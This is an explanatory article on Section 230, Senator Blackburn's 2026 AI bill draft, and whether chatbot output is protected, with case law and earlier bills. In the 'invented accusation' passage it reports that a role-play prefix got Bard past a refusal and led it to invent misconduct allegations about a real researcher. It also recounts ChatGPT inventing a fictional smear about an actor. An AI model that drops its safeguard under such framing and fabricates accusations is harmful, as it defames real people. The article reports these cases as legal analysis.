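# Section 230 and AI in Senator Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Draft

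## What Section 230 does and what the draft is

Section 230 of the US Communications Act of 1934, which Congress added in 1996, shields online services from liability for what other people post on them. On 18 March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released a discussion draft of a long bill on artificial intelligence, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. One part would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Other parts would create new federal grounds for suing companies that build AI systems.

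The repeal title would end Section 230's protection for every website, app and access provider that now relies on it. It does not mention AI, and it would not by itself make anyone liable. The liability titles are about AI but do not change the text of Section 230. The draft's effect on AI companies comes from the repeal and liability titles together.

### The text of the law

The operative text of Section 230 takes up less than two pages of the U.S. Code, under the heading *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Its central sentence, subsection (c)(1), bars anyone from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider."

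Subsection (f) defines both technical terms. An interactive computer service is any information service, system or access software provider that lets multiple users reach a computer server. Courts have read this definition broadly. In *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service overview, Brannon and Holmes (2024) list Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist among the companies that qualify, along with broadband providers, web hosts, and even libraries and employers that give people access to a computer.

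An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of a piece of online content. The phrase "in whole or in part" limits the immunity considerably, because a company that shares responsibility for an item with the user who posted it loses protection for that item. Many courts ask whether the service made a "material contribution" to the content. Under that test, a service loses its immunity if it is responsible for what makes the content illegal, as the Congressional Research Service explains in a shorter paper, also called *Section 230* (2024). A service can therefore make some edits to a user's words without losing immunity, but it can't add the part that makes them illegal.

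Suppose a diner falsely claims on a review site that a named chef knowingly served spoiled fish. The chef can sue the diner for defamation, but Section 230 bars a suit against the site because it would treat the site as the publisher of the diner's words. If the site's own staff write the same sentence in the company newsletter, Section 230 does not protect the company, because nobody else provided the information and the company is the information content provider. A chatbot's answer fits neither case neatly, since the user supplies the prompt and the company's system supplies the words.

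Subsection (c)(2) deals with moderation. A service is not liable for acting "voluntarily" and "in good faith" to restrict material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. A companion clause protects those who supply filtering tools to others. Unlike (c)(1), subsection (c)(2) has a good-faith condition and is not limited to other people's content. The two overlap in practice because courts have also applied (c)(1) to decisions to take content down, as Brannon and Holmes note. Subsection (c)(1) is the relevant provision for AI output because people who sue over a chatbot's answer usually complain about what it produced, not about what someone removed.

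Subsection (e) lists the laws that Section 230 does not disturb:

- **Federal criminal law.** A defendant in a federal prosecution cannot invoke the shield. Most courts that have considered the point still apply it to civil suits based on violations of criminal statutes.
- **Intellectual property.** Copyright and trademark claims go ahead as if Section 230 did not exist.
- **Communications privacy.** The exception covers the federal wiretapping statute of 1986 and similar state laws.
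- **Sex trafficking.** Congress added this exception in 2018. It opens the way to certain civil claims under federal trafficking law and to some state prosecutions.
- **Consistent state law.** States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but no one may bring a claim under a state or local law that is inconsistent with it.

The last item restricts lawsuits more than it permits them. Defamation, negligence and most product liability claims arise under state law, so Section 230 has most of its effect through the ban on inconsistent state claims.

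### Why Congress passed it

Before 1996, courts treated online services under defamation categories developed for print. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for a libel it repeats as if it had written the libel itself. A distributor, such as a bookshop or a library, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. Two trial courts in New York applied this distinction to early online services and reached opposite results.

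The earlier case, *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), was a suit for libel, business disparagement and unfair competition over Rumorville, a publication CompuServe carried on its database. Judge Leisure granted CompuServe summary judgment on all claims. An outside contractor ran the forum that carried Rumorville, and CompuServe had no chance to review the publication before it went online. The court treated CompuServe like a newsstand and held that it was not liable because it neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements.

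Prodigy, a competitor, marketed itself as a family-oriented service. Someone posted on its "Money Talk" board that a share offering involving the brokerage Stratton Oakmont was a "major criminal fraud", and the brokerage sued Prodigy for libel. Prodigy pointed out that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many for anyone to review by hand. But it also published content guidelines, ran software that screened posts for offensive language, and relied on "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Ain held that these choices made Prodigy a publisher. He agreed with the CompuServe ruling and thought the law should generally treat bulletin boards like bookstores or libraries, but he found that Prodigy had lost that status through its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control".

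Together, the rulings discouraged moderation, because a service that removed some offensive posts became liable for every libel it missed, while one that removed nothing had only a distributor's limited liability. Justice Ain considered this objection but rejected it because he expected the market to compensate services for the extra risk of moderating. Representative Christopher Cox called the result "backward" on the House floor, and he and then-Representative Ron Wyden proposed the amendment that became Section 230. According to the conference report quoted by Brannon and Holmes, one of the amendment's specific purposes was to overrule the Prodigy decision.

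Courts soon read the law more broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown user had advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and given Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number as the contact. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement, received threatening calls and complained to America Online, which took the post down, but a similar one replaced it. Zeran argued that Section 230 had abolished only publisher liability, so a service that knew about a harmful post could still be liable as a distributor. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit disagreed. It read (c)(1) as barring any suit over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", which include deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. Most other appeals courts adopted this reasoning, though Brannon and Holmes see signs of a retreat in some recent decisions. The *Zeran* reading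 gives services more protection than CompuServe had in 1991, because it covers even a service that knows of a libel and leaves it up.

### How the shield ends a lawsuit

Much of Section 230's practical value lies in timing. A defendant can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end the case at the start on the ground that the claim fails even if every alleged fact is true. To decide whether (c)(1) defeats a claim, courts ask three things:

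1. Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service?
2. Does the claim treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker?
3. Does the claim arise from information that another information content provider supplied?

Section 230 protects a defendant only if the answer to all three questions is "yes." When it is, the claim ends, often before the defendant has handed over internal documents or sent an employee to testify. Brannon and Holmes cite a survey by the legal scholar David Ardia of federal rulings from 1996 to September 2009. Nearly all the decisions that survived appeal came at the motion to dismiss or at summary judgment, the later stage at which a judge can still decide a case without a trial. The survey predates chatbots by more than a decade, but it shows how rarely these disputes reached a jury.

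Plaintiffs can sometimes overcome Section 230 on the second question. Claims that a company failed to warn of a danger or broke a promise have done better than defamation claims, because they need not depend on the company's role as a publisher. Claims that an online service has a defective design have had mixed results, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suits against AI developers often allege defective design.

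Repealing Section 230 would remove a defence but would not by itself make anyone liable. The Congressional Research Service points out that a plaintiff would still have to prove a violation of some other law that prohibits the conduct. The draft would create several new legal claims, in titles separate from the repeal.

### The discussion draft

In the text that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published, "TRUMP AMERICA AI" stands for "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across ...". The bill has 291 pages and 17 titles, which cover subjects as varied as data-centre electricity costs, layoffs, copyright and political bias in chatbots.

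The draft's stated aim is to replace a "patchwork of state laws" with a single national standard. In the press release, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the senator called on Congress to "establish one federal rulebook for AI", as President Trump had asked it to in an executive order the previous December. The release groups the provisions by whom they are meant to protect: children, creators, conservatives and communities. It lists the end of Section 230 under children, in a three-word bullet point. Blackburn had published a summary of the plan in December 2025, and Axios, in *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*, reported that this earlier version proposed only reforms to Section 230.

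A discussion draft is a proposal that a legislator circulates for reactions before introducing a bill, and it has no legal force. The first page carries the standard wording that Mrs. Blackburn "introduced the following bill", but the spaces for the bill number and committee are blank, and Roll Call reported after the release, in *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, that she had not yet introduced it. To become law, the draft would have to be introduced, pass both chambers in identical form, and receive the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and any clause could change during that process. Blackburn told a Senate hearing on the day of the release that the president had asked for "just a guideline as to where we start on the discussion".

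Much of the text comes from bills that other senators had already written. Roll Call traces the repeal of Section 230 to Lindsey Graham, the ban on companion chatbots for minors to Josh Hawley, the product liability rules to Richard Durbin, and the right over digital replicas to Chris Coons. This may explain why the titles are not always consistent with each other. Several have their own definitions, enforcers and rules on state law. Six of the 17 titles concern Section 230 and liability for AI.

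| Title | What it would do | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users | Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general |
| III (Sunset Section 230 Act) | Repeal Section 230 two years after enactment | No one; it creates no duties |
| V (GUARD Act) | Require age checks for chatbots, bar minors from AI companions, and punish those who knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that endanger minors sexually or encourage suicide or violence | U.S. Attorney General; state attorneys general |
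| VII (AI LEAD Act) | Make developers, and some deployers, liable for harm from defective AI systems | U.S. Attorney General; state attorneys general; individuals and classes of individuals |
| XII (NO FAKES Act) | Give each person a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness | Holders of the right, through civil suits |
| XVII | Preserve generally applicable law and set the default effective date | No one; it creates no duties |

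Title VII defines a "developer" as a person who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and a "deployer" as a person who uses or operates one, for themselves or others.

Title XVII fits awkwardly with the promise of one rulebook. Although its heading refers to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, Section 1701 provides that nothing in the Act preempts "any generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", including law that may address AI. The section-by-section summary from Blackburn's office describes the title in the same way. Title VII would override state law only where the two conflict, and Title V would preserve any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as it does. A family suing over a chatbot could therefore bring an ordinary state negligence claim alongside a federal one. This makes the repeal of Section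 230 more important, since Section 230 now blocks state claims that are inconsistent with it.

The draft's provisions would also take effect at different times. Titles I, V and VII would take effect 180 days after enactment, the default for titles that do not set their own date, but the Title III repeal of Section 230 would take effect after two years. For about eighteen months, people could sue under the AI LEAD Act while Section 230 was still in force, and a developer could still raise it as a defence if someone else had supplied the content at issue. Section 230 would not be a defence to charges under the GUARD Act's criminal provisions, even when those provisions first took effect, because it has never applied to federal prosecutions.

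## Does Section 230 protect what a chatbot writes?

Repealing Section 230 would hurt an AI company only where the law protects it now. Whether it protects a chatbot's answers depends on the third question courts ask, which is whether another information content provider supplied the information. If the company is itself an information content provider of its model's output, it has no Section 230 defence, so repeal would take nothing away. If the only providers are the user who typed the prompt and the people who wrote the training text, repeal would remove a defence that can end a suit at the start.

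By the summer of 2026, no court had squarely decided whether Section 230 protects what a chatbot writes. Most published commentators think it does not cover new text that a model composes. The answer is less certain when the model repeats, condenses or alters something a user supplied.

### "In whole or in part"

Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's output depends heavily on the words "in part" in the definition of an information content provider. The technology policy scholar Matt Perault pointed out in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023) that Congress could immunise language models just by deleting those two words, because a company would then lose protection only for content it had created alone.

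The material contribution test keeps "in part" from covering every minor edit. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court decided in 2008. Roommates.com matched people who wanted to share housing, and fair housing groups accused it of helping users discriminate. The site made users disclose protected characteristics through drop-down menus, as a Daily Journal article explains. Its search and email systems used sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children to limit the listings each subscriber saw. The court held that these features contributed materially to the alleged discrimination, so Section 230 did not protect them.

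The site also had an open text box in which users described the roommate they wanted. Section 230 did protect the company from liability for what users wrote there, even if it was discriminatory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the court suggested that a site may offer "neutral tools" for posting as long as they do not contribute materially to illegal activity. A website could therefore be the creator of some of its content and only the host of the rest.

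Courts developed this test for content that began with a user. With a chatbot, the company's system generates the words, and the dispute is over whether the user's part in the exchange makes those words someone else's content. A court might not need to decide whether the chatbot is a neutral tool because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, it could find that the AI provider created the output.

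### The argument against protection

The case against protecting AI companies has five steps:

1. Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided.
2. A company that is responsible for even part of an item's creation or development is one of its providers.
3. A language model composes new sentences in response to a prompt, which is a form of creation or development.
4. The company that builds and runs the model is responsible for what it generates.
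5. If the generated words are what make the item unlawful, the company has contributed materially to the illegality and cannot use Section 230.

Most people accept this reading of the statute but disagree about whether composing text from a prompt counts as creation and who is responsible for the result. Perault noted that Twitter does not draft its users' tweets and most Google results only point to existing websites, whereas ChatGPT drafts text on request. He found it "difficult to imagine" a court concluding that ChatGPT had no part in developing that text. He made an exception for a model that only ranks search results or highlights passages in them. He feared that litigation would keep useful products off the market, and he suggested a narrow, temporary immunity for language models.

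Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this question in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. "Artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today," he said, and such content "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". Those verbs come from Section 230's definition of an access software provider, one of the kinds of service it covers. On this reading, the definition covers software that picks out or digests other people's material, but writing a poem goes beyond it.

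Perault took Gorsuch's remark as a sign that language models would probably fall outside Section 230. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) reproduces a longer passage, which is more tentative. Gorsuch restated a lawyer's argument as he understood it, asked the lawyer to assume it was right, and then turned to recommendations. The Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230, so the remark has no legal force.

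The two legislators who wrote Section 230 reached the same conclusion as Perault. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) reports that Christopher Cox told the Washington Post in 2023 that "Section 230 will not be a defense" when someone challenges content ChatGPT has created. Ron Wyden agrees, according to Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. Their opinion is some evidence of the law's purpose, but judges interpret the text Congress enacted in 1996 and need not follow what two members said about it 27 years later. Cox also described a stricter rule than many courts apply. He said that a protected service must not have contributed to the content at all, while those courts ask whether it contributed to the illegality.

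An AI company might object to the fourth step by arguing that it cannot predict every answer, so the chatbot may be a separate information content provider that the company merely hosts. Applying the term to a chatbot would be odd, since its definition covers a "person or entity". It would also leave an injured person with nobody to sue. The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in Reason, wrote in 2023 that immunity for libellous AI output would "completely cut off any recourse".

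### The argument for protection

Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, argued the opposite in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She began with search engine cases. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google over a search result that wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. Google's software had shortened and reformatted text from another site. The appeals court held that Section 230 barred his suit because those changes did not contribute materially to the alleged defamation. Two trial courts reached the same result on autocomplete, which suggests search terms, reasoning that the suggestions showed only what other websites and users had already connected with the plaintiff's name.

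Miers read these cases as showing that software can condense and rearrange other people's material without making its operator a creator. She argued that ChatGPT does the same thing on a larger scale. It produces nothing until a user enters a prompt, and the user is an information content provider. In her account, its answers consist entirely of third-party information taken from the web. Nothing about the service encourages unlawful prompts, and OpenAI's safeguards block many of them. She concluded that ChatGPT resembles the open text box in *Roommates.com* and that anything unlawful in an answer comes from someone other than OpenAI. She accepted that the company would probably lose protection if it hard-coded unlawful responses.

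The claim about training text is the weakest part of this argument. Models sometimes generate assertions that appear nowhere in their training data, and the Congressional Research Service observes that a court could treat these as entirely new information from the provider. Even an answer assembled from true facts may not be protected. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a website sold telephone records that it had paid researchers to obtain, and the appeals court held the operator responsible for developing the records even though they came from other people. The advocacy group Public Knowledge rejects the training argument because a person cannot escape responsibility for a statement by explaining "I learned it on YouTube!" Miers conceded in a comment under her own article that the remixing argument was not the strongest one, and she preferred to rely on the user's prompt.

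The argument that the user supplied the content through the prompt is better, but it only works for some prompts. A user who types out a libel and asks for a more polished version has supplied the unlawful part, but when a user just asks who somebody is and gets a false answer, the falsehood did not come from the question. The words "in part" also mean that the user and the company can both be providers of the same item, so the user's responsibility does not cancel the company's.

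The comparison with neutral tools does not fit well either. In the cases that protected neutral tools, a person had written the unlawful text and the software displayed or sorted it, whereas a chatbot generates the text. Some scholars still think a language model is neutral because it applies the same process to every prompt, whether the result is lawful or not.

Miers has since changed her mind. She told Reason that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems" and that Section 230 doesn't protect their providers because they at least partly create the output. She still finds it hard to justify liability when a company took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately bypassed them, and she expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity. The technology writer Mike Masnick had found her original argument convincing. In Above the Law, he asked where a court could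 draw the line between a search engine that summarises web pages in response to a query and a chatbot that generates an answer from them.

### How the design of a system affects the answer

Henderson and colleagues place AI systems on a spectrum from a search engine, which retrieves existing material, to a "creative engine", which produces new material. The closer a system is to retrieval, the more likely Section 230 is to protect it. Most generative models are near the creative end.

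A company could make its chatbot work more like a retrieval tool by allowing it only to quote. That would probably bring it under the search engine cases, though a quotation can still mislead. In the paper's example, someone asks how to respond to a seizure, and the system quotes a medical website's list of things to avoid without saying to avoid them. The company might lose protection because the system's selection reversed the website's meaning. Many chatbots instead retrieve several documents and paraphrase them. Their answers draw on third-party text but can include false statements that appear in none of the documents.

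Section 230 may give AI companies an incentive to take less care over their models' answers, because taking more care may weaken their claim to immunity. Companies hire contractors to write example answers and grade the system's responses, partly to make it safer and more truthful, but this makes the output look more like the company's own speech. Ratings from ordinary users would fit Section 230 better because they come from third parties, but malicious users can manipulate them. Prodigy was in a similar position in 1995, when it lost its protection as a distributor because it moderated content.

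The company that offers a chatbot is not always the one that built the model. Henderson and colleagues think a site that only hosts other people's models probably has Section 230 protection, while the makers of those models may not. A model that runs entirely on a user's own device may not be an interactive computer service at all, because it may not give "multiple users" access to a server.

### What the courts have done so far

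AI companies have given judges few chances to settle the question. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the law firm's April survey, found that many chatbot suits proceed on theories that do not depend on Section 230. Plaintiffs object to how a company designed its product, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and judges apply ordinary negligence, product liability or defamation law. Fortune (2025) quoted one observer who took Character.AI's decision not to raise Section 230 as a sign that the company doubted the defence would work. That inference is plausible, but other companies can still raise the defence.

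The few relevant rulings lean against protection. In July 2026, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 in generative AI cases, at least on a motion to dismiss. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), called the issue a "battleground" in May. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2023 that would have excluded generative AI from Section 230, but Congress did not pass it.

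### Applying the test to five kinds of output

The result depends on who supplied the part that makes an item unlawful. The outcomes below are predictions from existing case law, except for the advertisement, which a court has ruled on.

| Output | What a user or other third party supplies | What the company's system supplies | Would Section 230 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented accusation | A question about a named person | The accusation | Almost certainly not |
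| An accurate summary of a user's false post | The false claim | A shorter wording of it | Probably |
| A chatbot character written by a user | The character's description | Each reply in the conversation | Probably for the description, probably not for the replies |
| An image altered at a user's request | The photograph and the instruction | The altered image | Probably not, if the alteration makes it unlawful |
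| An advertisement rewritten by a platform's AI tool | The original message | New text and images | No, on the facts alleged in *Bouck v. Meta* |

**An invented accusation.** In 2023, Peter Henderson and colleagues asked Google's chatbot Bard what Henderson was accused of, and it declined to answer. When they put "Be a great private investigator" in front of the question, Bard generated detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct, with quotations that Henderson had never uttered. The added instruction got past a safeguard, but it contained none of the allegations. No third party had provided the information, so Google would have had little basis for a Section 230 defence. The user's role in bypassing the safeguard might still affect whether Google was at fault, but that is a separate question. The draft's repeal title would change almost nothing for output like this.

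**An accurate summary of a user's false post.** Suppose a review site's chatbot reports that one diner accuses a chef of knowingly serving spoiled fish, and the diner made it up. Perault would probably count the summary as development, since he regarded summarising search results as an example of it. The material contribution test favours protection, because the diner supplied the libel and a faithful paraphrase adds nothing to its illegality, much as Google's edits added nothing in *O'Kroley*. Repeal could therefore change the outcome of such a case.

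The company's position is much weaker if the summary introduces an error. The Congressional Research Service describes a suit against Microsoft by a man who said that an AI-generated summary on Bing had mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. A summary like that can be false even if every source is accurate. A regional court in Munich considered a similar error in 2026, after Google's AI Overviews wrongly connected two publishers with scams. The court treated the overview as Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *Liability stories*. German courts do not apply Section 230, but an American judge could reason the same way about who created the false statement.

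Some services let users write a chatbot character, with a name, a personality and instructions, for others to talk to. If the description itself defames a real person, it is third-party content like any other post. The replies are harder to classify because the company's model generates them and the description only guides it. An author who instructed a character to encourage self-harm would share responsibility for what it produced. But the company would still have generated the words, and shared responsibility is enough to make it a provider of that content. If the description was harmless and the conversation turned dangerous anyway, the author contributed nothing unlawful, and the company would have an even weaker claim to protection.

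Three teenagers from Tennessee have sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. The case could test the limits of Section 230 (Miller, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, 2026). xAI could argue that a user chose the photographs and asked for the changes. But the original photographs were lawful, and Grok produced the sexual content that made the new images unlawful, unlike software that brightens a photograph that was already unlawful. Courts may not reach the issue soon. In a proposed class action in San José over sexualised Grok images, xAI was still asking the judge to halt the case while it sought a transfer to Texas (KQED, *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, 2026).

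### The rewritten advertisement: *Bouck v. Meta*

*Bouck v. Meta* began with a fraud involving China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock. Scammers ran Facebook and Instagram ads in which well-known financial figures appeared to offer investment tips. One showed Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, promoting a group that promised daily returns of 30 to 40 per cent. People who responded joined WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers persuaded them to buy the stock. The share price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days in January 2025. It fell to 15 cents the next day, when the market learned that the scammers' associates had secretly acquired 240 million shares to sell. The investors say they lost more than $300 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction*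 (2026).

The investors sued Meta, which owns all three services, and Meta invoked Section 230. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that defence on 24 March 2026. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) show that his ruling depended on Meta's advertising tools. One tool chose the images and layout likely to perform best, and another mixed and matched the advertiser's materials. A third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to add new text and images. The investors alleged that the scammers had used the tools to produce at least 86 variations of the Subramanian advertisements.

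Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. Seeborg responded by citing an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced versions with those words and wrote new pitches, including one for a "proven system" that would bring steady weekly income. Seeborg accepted that the tool needed "inspiration from the scammers", but he held that "that language is still the creation of Meta". He thereby rejected the argument that a prompt makes the resulting text the user's content. In his blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman sees a wider implication: on one reading, Section 230 would cover output that copies a source or a prompt word for word, but not anything new that the model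 adds.

Seeborg reached the opposite result the same day in *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which financial professionals objected to scammers using their likenesses in false endorsements for similar stock frauds. He granted Meta's motion in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026). The plaintiffs had alleged that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements, but not that its AI helped write them. In his view, the scammers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements, and Meta had merely given them content-neutral tools for distribution. Together, the two decisions suggest that Section 230 can still protect a company that uses AI to promote a fraudulent advertisement, but not one whose AI generates part of the fraud.

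*Bouck* is weak authority, however. Seeborg assumed that the allegations were true, as a judge must on a motion to dismiss, and nobody has proved which words in the advertisements Meta's software wrote. That could have mattered at trial, because the false endorsements at the centre of the scheme may have come entirely from the scammers. The decision does not bind other courts, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter say that no court in the Ninth Circuit had previously let a claim proceed on the theory that a platform created unlawful advertising when a third party generated it with the platform's AI tool. *Bouck* also concerned an advertising product, so it does not settle how Section 230 applies to a conversation with a chatbot.

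Seeborg had allowed the investors' claims for aiding and abetting fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment to go ahead (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). On 11 June he dismissed the case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars large class actions under state law over false statements connected with trades in certain securities. The investors had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to create the fraudulent advertisements. But if Meta had done so, their suit was about Meta's own false statements, which had led them to buy shares, and the 1998 Act barred it.

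The dismissal was without prejudice, so the investors may sue again. According to Goldman's blog, they probably won't bring a federal securities claim, because such claims are hard to plead. On 17 July another judge in the same district followed Seeborg and held that the 1998 act also barred two related suits against Meta.

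## Earlier bills: excluding generative AI or ending Section 230 for everyone

Before Blackburn released her draft, members of Congress had proposed two ways to stop AI companies from relying on Section 230. One was a carve-out, which would remove protection against one kind of claim and leave the rest of the law in place. The other was to repeal Section 230 for everyone, including AI companies. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote the main carve-out bill in 2023. By the end of 2025, both senators were sponsoring full repeal.

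### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 1993, *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (U.S. Congress, 2023), on 14 June 2023. Its single operative section would have amended Section 230 to define generative AI and add an exception for claims that involve it.

The definition covers any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from a person's prompts or other data. A system with this capability is covered even if it generated nothing in the case at hand. Both sides of the debate assumed that generating text alone was enough, although the word "and", read literally, might limit the definition to systems that can produce every medium listed.

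The exception applies if the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by the online service. "Provision" covers companies that offer a chatbot to the public, and "use" also covers services that run generative AI for their own purposes, such as summarising reviews or checking posts against their rules. The test in S. 1993 is much looser than the material contribution test it would have replaced, because AI can be involved in a dispute without causing the harm.

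A service that fell within the exception would have lost the protection of subsection (c)(1), as well as the clause protecting suppliers of filtering tools and the ban on state claims inconsistent with Section 230. It would have kept only (c)(2)(A), which protects good-faith decisions to restrict objectionable material. The exception covered civil suits and criminal charges under both federal and state law. Among criminal cases, it would have affected only state prosecutions, since Section 230 has never limited federal ones.

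The bill would have removed Section 230 protection only from providers, leaving it in place for users, such as someone who forwards another person's post.

In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), the sponsors of S. 1993 promised to empower people harmed by generative AI to sue the companies responsible. The bill would have done this only by removing a defence, not by creating a new legal claim. It set no effective date, so it would have applied from enactment.

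### How far the exception would have reached

The bill would have made little difference in a case over the accusations that Google's chatbot Bard invented about Peter Henderson. The exception would plainly have applied, but Google had little basis for a Section 230 defence even without it. The bill would mainly have spared a plaintiff from having to argue that Section 230 did not apply.

S. 1993 would have mattered more to the review site whose chatbot accurately summarises a diner's false post about a chef. Section 230 probably protects the site now, but the bill would have removed that protection because the site used generative AI to write the summary. The chef could then have sued the site for defamation.

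It is less clear whether Section 230 would have protected the site from a claim over the diner's original post. If the site only hosted the post, Section 230 would still have applied, because the conduct behind the claim would have involved no AI. But if the diner had drafted the post with the site's AI writing assistant, or a generative model had chosen it for the top of the page, the chef could have argued that the claim involved generative AI, even though every false word came from the diner.

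### The criticism that it covered ordinary websites

The law firm Proskauer pointed out that the exception could apply to any online service with generative AI built in. The firm suspected that the drafters had not intended this, since their press release referred to stripping immunity from "AI companies".

A coalition of advocacy groups made a longer version of this argument in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 11 December 2023. According to TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk*, the think tank organised the letter after learning that Hawley planned to "hotline" the bill, a way to pass it quickly if no senator objected. R Street Institute's *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023) lists signatories including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, as well as free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity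 and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. They did not agree on whether Section 230 covers AI output, but they all objected that the bill would expose services to lawsuits over content that people had written themselves.

The signatories' main example was a musician who writes libellous lyrics and uses an online AI tool to produce the song with synthetic vocals. The musician is responsible for every false word, but the tool's maker would lose its Section 230 defence because the song involved generative AI. The signatories thought the definition also covered autocomplete, autocorrect and perhaps grammar checkers, and that a social network offering such features could become liable for everything its users posted.

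That last claim goes too far. If someone types a post without help, the conduct at issue in a lawsuit over the post doesn't involve autocomplete just because the site offers that feature. The coalition's argument about proof was stronger. A platform can't reliably tell which posts its tools helped to write, since users may save AI output and paste it in later. A plaintiff would only have to allege plausibly that AI was involved to get past a motion to dismiss, and the company would then face the cost of litigation even if the case was weak. A platform that wanted to avoid this risk might have had to drop its AI features.

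The letter also objected to the bill's effect on moderation. OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to label sample posts and refine its content policies. Courts dismiss most suits over moderation decisions under (c)(1), but a service would lose that protection if it used generative AI to make those decisions. It would then have to rely on (c)(2)(A) and show that it acted voluntarily and in good faith, which usually depends on facts that a judge can't settle at the start of a case. The signatories asked how anyone could establish the "good faith" of an AI system. A court could consider the good faith of the company that chose and configured the system, but that would also require evidence.

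Another objection was that S. 1993 would have removed Section 230's protection against some state laws. In March 2023, a member of the Texas House had proposed making it a crime to provide information on how to obtain abortion drugs, and making online services liable for giving Texans access to such information. Section 230 would have blocked enforcement against services that merely hosted it. Under S. 1993, Texas could have enforced such a law whenever the service's own generative AI was involved, though the First Amendment might still have prevented this.

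The coalition also thought it perverse that users would keep their immunity. If someone tricked ChatGPT into giving a defamatory answer and then reposted it, Section 230 might protect that person while OpenAI faced a lawsuit. That protection would apply only if the answer counted as someone else's content. A user who put the libel into the prompt would be at least partly responsible for creating it, and so would probably not be immune.

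R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* describes a real exchange of this kind. When told to assume that the actor Tony Danza hated puppies and to make up a reason, ChatGPT suggested a rare allergy and added that the story was fiction. A user could cut the disclaimers and publish the rest. The article warns that S. 1993 would make OpenAI liable for content that the user had forced it to assemble. But the bill would only have let Danza's lawyers argue that OpenAI was liable. They would still have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault, which is hard when ChatGPT labelled its answer as fiction.

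### Would the bill have clarified the law or changed it?

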